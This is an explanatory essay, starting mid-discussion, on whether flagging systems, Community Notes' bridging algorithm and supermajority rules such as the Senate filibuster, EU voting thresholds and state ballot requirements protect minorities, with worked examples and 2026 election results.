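Judicial review does not correct an unfair list of groups. Jews, Roma and people who reject ethnic labels have no delegation in the upper house and no vital-interest veto. This leaves them weaker than Alliance, whose members can at least sign a petition. People may also accuse courts of taking sides, especially where the judges come from the rival communities.

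### Why counting flags fails online

Websites let users flag posts as abusive or misleading. Suppose a site hides any post that receives 20 flags. A coordinated group of 25 people can then hide any post, even if a million other readers see nothing wrong with it, because the site does not count readers who choose not to flag. One person with enough false accounts can do the same. In 2010 journalists reported that a group of conservative users of the news site Digg had organised through a mailing list to "bury" stories they disliked.

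Raising the number to 1,000 would stop the 25 people, but it would also protect an abusive post that only 500 people had seen. Counting flags as a share of views would fix this, but if 80% of a site's users belong to one political camp, they can flag the other camp's posts at a high rate without any coordination. The majority can then silence minorities with a flag meant to protect them. On large platforms, flags usually prompt moderators or software to review a post but do not decide the outcome.

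### How Community Notes weighs agreement

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) started in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and these ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it well.

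In the core method that X has published, a program predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate notes. The terms fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, measures support that the raters' viewpoints do not explain.

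Nobody labels the raters as left or right. The program chooses all these numbers to make its predictions closely match the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the μ and *i* terms as on the viewpoint terms, so the program attributes support to a shared viewpoint when that fits the ratings reasonably well. According to its published guide, X shows a note only if it has at least five ratings and a score iₙ of at least 0.40, and excludes notes with a very strong viewpoint.

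Suppose 100 people rate three notes. Ninety belong to a camp with a viewpoint of +1, and ten to a camp with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.2 and every iᵤ be 0, and ignore the penalties. Each note's score is then the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.2.

| Note | Approval in the large camp | Approval in the small camp | Approval overall | Score iₙ | Shown? |
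|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.30 | No |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 100% | 30% | 93% | 0.45 | Yes |

A plain count would put A ahead of B, but A's support comes entirely from one camp. Another thousand approving members of that camp would not raise A's score. The rule is still looser than a concurrent majority, since C succeeds even though most of the smaller camp rejects it. It also has no official list of groups, so it avoids the problem of people who belong to none. But a single viewpoint scale may miss a minority whose disagreements with everyone else do not follow the main political division.

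### Coverage, delay and manipulation

In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% had not been published. Meta introduced a similar system in the United States in 2025 and said in September that it had published 6% of the first 15,000 notes. Many notes are inaccurate, duplicate one another or concern posts that need no correction, so these figures do not establish that the systems wrongly rejected the rest. But the rule will also reject an accurate note if one camp refuses to accept it, which is most likely on the most divisive questions.

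Agreement also takes time. The same institute found that the average delay before publication fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, which is still long after most posts have stopped spreading. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated from about 40,000 posts that a note reduced reposts by about 46% after it appeared, but by only about 11% over the post's whole life, because so much of the sharing had already happened. In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI programs write notes and people rate them. This can produce notes sooner, but they still have to wait for enough ratings from both camps.

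The system is harder to capture than a plain vote count, but organised users can still exploit it. In simulations of the Community Notes method, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that dishonest raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could keep selected helpful notes from appearing. They would only need to make a good note look divisive. To publish a bad note, they would need approval from people who normally disagree with them, or would first have to build up false rating histories on both sides.

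## Whether supermajority rules protect minorities, 2004 to 2026

A fixed supermajority rule applies whether or not anyone flags a proposal. Its supporters usually say that it protects minorities from a bare majority, but in 2004 the political scientist Anthony McGann argued that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any higher threshold.

### McGann's argument

1. A supermajority rule favours the status quo, so it protects people who like existing arrangements at the expense of those who need a change.
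2. Nobody who writes a constitution knows what the status quo will be in fifty years. Even if a law keeps the same wording, courts reinterpret it and technology changes its effects. Rules about who owns an employee's ideas, for example, matter more now that people often change jobs.
3. People who do not know which group they will belong to should therefore consider the worst case, a bad outcome that they cannot overturn by joining with others.
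4. A higher threshold never shortens the list of such outcomes and may lengthen it, because more people have to agree to a change. The worst outcome on the list may get worse, but it cannot get better.
5. Simple majority has the lowest threshold that cannot produce two contradictory decisions, so it gives the most protection against the worst case.

Suppose three groups, each with a third of the votes, are dividing 100 units. Each group votes as a bloc for whichever division gives it more.

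| Division | X | Y | Z | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| Z makes Y an offer | 0 | 60 | 40 | Y and Z |
| X makes Z an offer | 50 | 0 | 50 | X and Z |
| Y makes X an offer | 60 | 40 | 0 | X and Y |

This is a majority cycle, which Riker saw as a reason to distrust majority voting. McGann argues that it protects minorities, because a group with nothing can always offer one of the winners a better deal. If changes needed 75% of the votes, all three groups would have to agree. X and Y would refuse to give up any of their 50 units, and Z would never get anything. If X had started with all 100 units, it could keep them for ever, whereas under simple majority Y and Z could take 50 each.

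A higher threshold can also deprive a small group of its influence. In another of McGann's examples, eight voters belong to camps of three, three and two. If five votes are enough, any two camps can pass a proposal, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. If six are needed, a proposal passes only when both larger camps support it, and the smallest camp's votes make no difference.

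The argument's weakness is that being able to overturn a bad outcome does not guarantee a good one. Every division in the table leaves one group with nothing. Z can find a partner to overturn any division that gives it less than 100 units, but so can X and Y. A later vote also cannot reverse some losses, such as the execution of the Athenian generals.

McGann expects politicians to respond to this insecurity by building broad coalitions, since anyone they leave out may split their majority later. He points to the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which elect their parliaments by proportional representation and pass ordinary laws by simple majority. These countries are stable and have a reputation for compromise. But they are also rich, with strong courts and civil services, so their voting rule may not explain much of this.

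### When the same group always wins

The argument fails if one group has a permanent majority. Suppose X has 55% of the votes, Y has 25% and Z has 20%. X can vote itself all 100 units, and Y and Z cannot form a winning coalition without X because they have only 45% between them.

If the status quo gave the groups 40, 30 and 30 units, a 75% rule would force X to find a partner. But X and Y could still vote for a division of 60, 40 and 0, since together they have 80% of the votes. Only a threshold above 80% would give Z a veto. If X already had everything, Y and Z could not change that under either rule.

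McGann accepts that his argument holds only where majorities shift. They did not shift in Northern Ireland's first parliament, which sat from 1921 to 1972. Unionists won every general election, and in 1929 they used their majority to abolish proportional representation for elections to the parliament. By the usual account, the only bill from nationalists that the parliament passed was a 1931 act to protect wild birds.

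### Schwartzberg's repeated majorities

In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules mainly because they give unequal weight to people's judgements. *A discussion of Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many* (2015) quotes her view that these rules bring "new liabilities associated with the biased judgments they generate and secure". The threshold biases the original decision and then makes it hard to correct.

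She accepts that people need fairly stable laws to plan their lives. Her alternative, "complex majoritarianism", would slow decisions down without raising the threshold. To amend a constitution, for example, a legislature would have to approve the change by majority vote on two separate occasions before ratification. The delay would give people time to reconsider, but a minority could not block a change for ever just by holding 40% of the votes.

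The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that requiring repeated votes is still biased towards the status quo, because a change has to win every vote while its opponents need to win only one. If a proposal has a 60% chance of winning each of two independent votes, it has only a 36% chance of winning both. Posner is right about the bias, but repeated votes stop changes whose support is temporary, whereas a higher threshold stops changes whose support is narrow, even if it lasts for decades.

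In Nevada, a citizens' initiative to amend the state constitution must win a simple majority at two successive general elections.

| Nevada initiative | First vote in favour | Second vote in favour | Result | Result if a single 60% vote had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable electricity, 2018 and 2020 | 59.3% | 57.8% | Passed | Fails |
| Open primaries and ranked ballots, 2022 and 2024 | 52.9% | 47.0% | Failed | Fails |
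| Abortion rights, 2024 and 2026 | 64.4% | 63.5%, with 98% counted | Passed | Passes |

Voters do not necessarily prefer repeated votes to a higher threshold. In 2024 North Dakotans rejected a measure requiring constitutional initiatives to pass twice, by 56.4% to 43.6%, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Constitutional Measure 2, Single Subject Requirement for Initiatives*. The measure would also have required more signatures and limited each initiative to one subject. Voters approved a single-subject rule on its own in June 2026, so they may have disliked the other parts.

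Posner's other objection is that supermajority rules are nearly universal, even in clubs, companies and charities that people join by choice. He thinks members adopt them for stability and to stop a temporary majority from taking what belongs to others. Their wide use is good evidence that people find them useful, but it is easier to leave a club than a country. A club's founders also choose its initial status quo, so they have their own reasons to make it hard to change.

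Adrian Vermeule's review of the book discussed several arguments against supermajority rules, including the argument, based on May's theorem, that they are not neutral between options. Michael Rappaport, who has defended supermajority rules with John McGinnis, answers this argument in *More on Supermajority Rules*, published in Law & Liberty. He accepts that a rule favouring one option needs a justification, but thinks there often is one. For example, people who tend to overeat may sensibly make it harder for themselves to accept food. Legislatures may likewise need a higher threshold to approve spending, because special interests push for spending, and to approve constitutional provisions, because mistakes in them are hard to repeal.

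The argument about spending depends on which decisions require a supermajority. Special interests also benefit from existing subsidies and tax breaks, so a rule that makes these harder to remove would help them.

### A special majority for either side

Under Goodin and List's symmetrical rule, both sides must meet the same threshold to win, and the question stays open if neither does. They defend the rule for cases where a bare majority is not enough but there is no reason to favour either side.

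One of their examples is a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. A regulator could license it if it is 90% sure that the drug works, ban it if it is 90% sure that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. Suppose 100 reviewers vote independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. A margin of six votes then gives 92% certainty, so 53 votes either way would be enough to license or ban the drug.

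High thresholds often leave questions open. If a body of 100 requires a two-thirds vote either to accept a proposal or to reject it, any 34 members can block either outcome. With 34 members in favour and 66 against, the question stays open, and 33 opponents would have to change sides for the proposal to pass.

Goodin and List quote Douglas Rae's objection that leaving a question open is also a decision. Rae challenged readers to postpone a decision on whether abortion is legal in a way they could explain to a pregnant woman. Goodin and List accept this and suggest that another body should decide when the vote is inconclusive. Courts could work out what follows from laws already passed by large enough majorities. In a federation, the question could go to the member states, much as the US Supreme Court left assisted suicide to the states in 1997.

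Letting the states decide helps a minority that forms a majority in at least one state. French speakers who are 20% of a country but 80% of one province could keep their schools there. State control doesn't help a group that is outnumbered everywhere, and it can leave a group under the control of the people most hostile to it. Southern senators who opposed federal civil rights laws argued that each state should decide for itself.

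### What the Senate's 60-vote rule blocked

A filibuster is an attempt to block a bill in the US Senate by refusing to end debate. From 1917, ending debate required the support of two thirds of the senators who voted, and in 1975 the Senate changed this to three fifths of all senators, normally 60. The House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators prevented a final vote on all three. The political scientists Sarah Binder and Steven Smith identified 30 measures that filibusters derailed between 1917 and 1994, half of which concerned civil rights.

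White southerners were the minority that used the filibuster most effectively, and they used it to protect their control over Black southerners, a more vulnerable minority. In 1964 supporters of the Civil Rights Act finally ended a filibuster of the bill by 71 votes to 29. More recent cases are less one-sided.

| Proposal | Votes for and against | Who benefited from its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status for immigrants who arrived illegally as children, 2010 | 55–41 | Opponents of legal status |
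| Background checks on more gun sales, 2013 | 54–46 | Gun owners and sellers |
| A ban on most abortions after 20 weeks, 2018 | 51–46 | Women seeking later abortions |

All three proposals had more supporters than opponents but needed 60 votes. The rule prevented a new restriction on abortion, but it also preserved a status quo that harmed young immigrants, who could not vote. Both results are consistent with McGann's first step.

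Every state has two senators regardless of population, so the 41 senators needed to block a bill under the Senate's 60-vote rule could come from states with about 11% of the US population. But a simple majority of 51 could also come from states with less than a fifth of the population, so the rule can sometimes protect most Americans from a majority of their senators.

The Senate filibuster lasts only as long as a majority of senators tolerate it. In 2013 Democrats voted 52 to 48 to let a simple majority close debate on most nominations, and in 2017 Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations. Certain budget bills already needed only a simple majority. A group that relies on the filibuster can lose its protection when the majority cares most about winning.

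### The EU's double threshold and national vetoes

Most European Union laws need the approval of the Council, where each member state has a minister. At least 55% of the states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, which protects small countries. Those states must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population, which protects large ones. Three large countries cannot block a proposal alone, even if they hold more than 35% of the population, because at least four states must vote against it.

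The double threshold gives small countries a lot of power if they act together. The 13 smallest have about 10% of the population, but if they all vote against a law, only 14 states remain and it fails. A country on its own has no such protection. In September 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other countries, although the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it. Hungary took in nobody under the scheme.

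Governments seldom lose votes in the Council of the European Union. The United Kingdom lost most often, in 12.3% of votes between 2009 and 2015, according to the political scientist Simon Hix. The high threshold may have encouraged governments to compromise, as its supporters hope. But the figure leaves out proposals that never came to a vote because they had too little support, and these matter most to a country that wants change.

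EU decisions on tax, foreign policy and the admission of new members generally need unanimity. Hungary, with about 2% of the EU's population, cannot block an ordinary law alone but can veto any of these decisions. In 2022 it held up a minimum tax on large companies and an €18 billion loan to Ukraine while the EU was deciding whether to freeze some of Hungary's EU funds over concerns about corruption. That December, Hungary lifted both vetoes in a deal that cut the amount to be frozen from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. Madison had warned that a minority with a veto could use an emergency to demand favours.

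### State rules on raising taxes

According to Goodin and List, at the end of the 1990s nearly a third of American states required a vote of three fifths, two thirds or three quarters of the legislature to raise taxes. Supporters say these rules protect taxpayers from a majority that wants to spend their money.

State supermajority rules probably hold taxes down. The economist Brian Knight found in 2000 that they had significantly reduced taxes, after allowing for the possibility that states adopt them because of their existing attitudes to tax. The effect on spending is less clear. Lee, Borcherding and Kang reported in *Public Spending and the Paradox of Supermajority Rule* (2014) that such rules could push spending up, because leaders must offer benefits to more legislators to win their votes.

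A legislator whose vote is needed to reach a supermajority can win concessions in return, as one did in California. Since 1978 the state's constitution has required two thirds of each house to approve a tax increase, so 14 of the 40 senators can block one. During a budget crisis in February 2009, Republican senator Abel Maldonado supplied the last vote for a package that included higher taxes. In return, the legislature agreed to put his plan for open primaries on the ballot.

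Lower taxes under a supermajority rule are not evidence that the rule protects vulnerable minorities. Since 2010, California has required a two-thirds vote for any change in state law that makes any taxpayer pay more. A simple majority can therefore create a tax break for one industry, but removing it takes two thirds. The rule then protects a minority that is usually not weak. In Mississippi, the convention of 1890 took the vote from most Black citizens, many of whom might have helped form future majorities. It also required three fifths of each house to pass a revenue bill, in order to protect property owners from those majorities.

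### Florida's abortion vote

Florida has required a 60% vote to amend its constitution since 2006. Several votes on minorities and on contested rights show the effects and limits of such a threshold.

| Amendment | Effect | In favour | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Ended same-sex marriage | 52.3% | Simple majority | Passed |
| Florida, 2008 | Banned same-sex marriage | 61.9% | 60% | Passed |
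| Florida, 2018 | Restored the vote to most people with felony convictions | 64.6% | 60% | Passed |
| Florida, 2024 | Would have protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb | 57.2% | 60% | Failed |

A 60% rule would have saved same-sex marriage in California, but it did not stop the ban passed on the same day in Florida, where the minority was less popular. Such a rule also does not always prevent a state from extending rights, as the 2018 vote shows.

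The abortion amendment fell about 300,000 votes short of 60%, so the ban the legislature had passed in 2023 on most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy stayed in force. Passing the ban had taken only a simple majority of legislators, but reversing it through the constitution took 60% of the voters. If the right to abortion had already been in the constitution, the same threshold would have protected it.

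Both sides could claim to be defending a vulnerable group, and a supermajority threshold gives no way to decide between their claims. Opponents of abortion wanted to protect the unborn, who cannot vote, and supporters of abortion rights wanted to protect women from a law that most voters were willing to overturn.

### Voting on the threshold itself

Eleven of the 49 states where legislatures can refer constitutional amendments to voters require a supermajority or some other special threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota voters to decide on 60% supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments* (2025). Most proposals to adopt such a requirement in other states have failed. The table uses the complete unofficial count for North Dakota and early returns for Utah.

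| Vote | Proposed rule | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2006 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 57.8% | Passed |
| South Dakota, 2018 | 55% for constitutional amendments | 45.7% | Failed |
| Arizona, 2022 | 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | 50.7% | Passed |
| Ohio, August 2023 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 42.9% | Failed |
| North Dakota, 2026 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 43.8% | Failed |
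| South Dakota, 2026 | 60% for constitutional amendments | 42.4% | Failed |
| Utah, 2026 | 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | 38% | Failed |

All seven proposals to raise the threshold for ballot measures needed only a simple majority to pass. None of them, including the two that passed, reached the threshold it proposed for other measures. Florida's abortion amendment won 57.2% of the vote but failed under a rule that had itself passed with 57.8%. Ohio voters rejected a 60% rule three months before they approved abortion rights with 56.8%, which would not have been enough under that rule.

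North Dakota's Measure 1 lost by 123,715 votes to 96,433 in the count that Minot Daily News published in *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026), before the state certified the election. Supporters, including Governor Kelly Armstrong, said that the constitution was too easy to change and that well-funded outside groups could exploit this. Opponents answered that the rule would give a veto to just over 40% of voters. Some opponents of abortion hoped the measure would block a future abortion-rights initiative. KFGO reported that one Washington group gave more than $1.9 million to the campaign against the measure, while a fund aligned with Armstrong spent more than $1.5 million supporting it.

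Unlike in South Dakota, the rule would have changed few recent results in North Dakota, where most amendments had won more than 60%. On the same day, school bonds in Bismarck and Surrey failed because they needed 60%, according to the North Dakota Secretary of State (2026).

South Dakotans voted 171,362 to 126,175 against the higher threshold. *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* (Wetsch, 2026) quotes a supporter of the threshold as saying that the constitution should not change "at the drop of a hat". Voters in the state had already rejected a 55% rule for amendments in 2018 and a 60% rule for tax measures in 2022 (Ballotpedia, *South Dakota Constitutional Amendment X, 55% Vote Requirement to Approve Constitutional Amendments*).

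Utah's campaign was more directly about a minority, because legislative leaders said that Amendment B would stop cities from outvoting rural areas on taxes. *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that the amendment was losing by 62% to 38% in early returns. About 190,000 Republicans opposed it, according to *4 in 10 Utah Republicans voted against Amendment B* (Schott, 2026), and they cast more than two thirds of the "no" votes in eight rural counties. Where nearly everyone is a Republican, most of the "no" votes will come from Republicans even if the amendment is popular, so this does not mean that most rural Republicans opposed it. Initiative supporters called the result a clear message to legislators, but Republican leaders doubted that voters had meant anything so broad, according to *Will defeat of Amendment B temper the Legislature’s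 battle over ballot initiatives?* (Gehrke, 2026).

These defeats show that most voters in three states did not want higher thresholds. The votes are a poor test of whether minorities need such thresholds, because a majority has an obvious reason to reject a limit on its own power.

California's measure would instead make supermajority rules harder to adopt. According to *2026 United States ballot measures*, a citizens' initiative to impose a higher threshold would itself have to reach that threshold, so an initiative requiring 60% for future measures would need 60% to pass. Such a rule would have stopped Florida's and Arizona's changes had it applied to them. Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*, grouped the measure with the attempts to require 60%, and reported on 5 November that it was behind with votes still to count. If it fails, a simple majority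 of Californians could still impose a supermajority rule on future voters.
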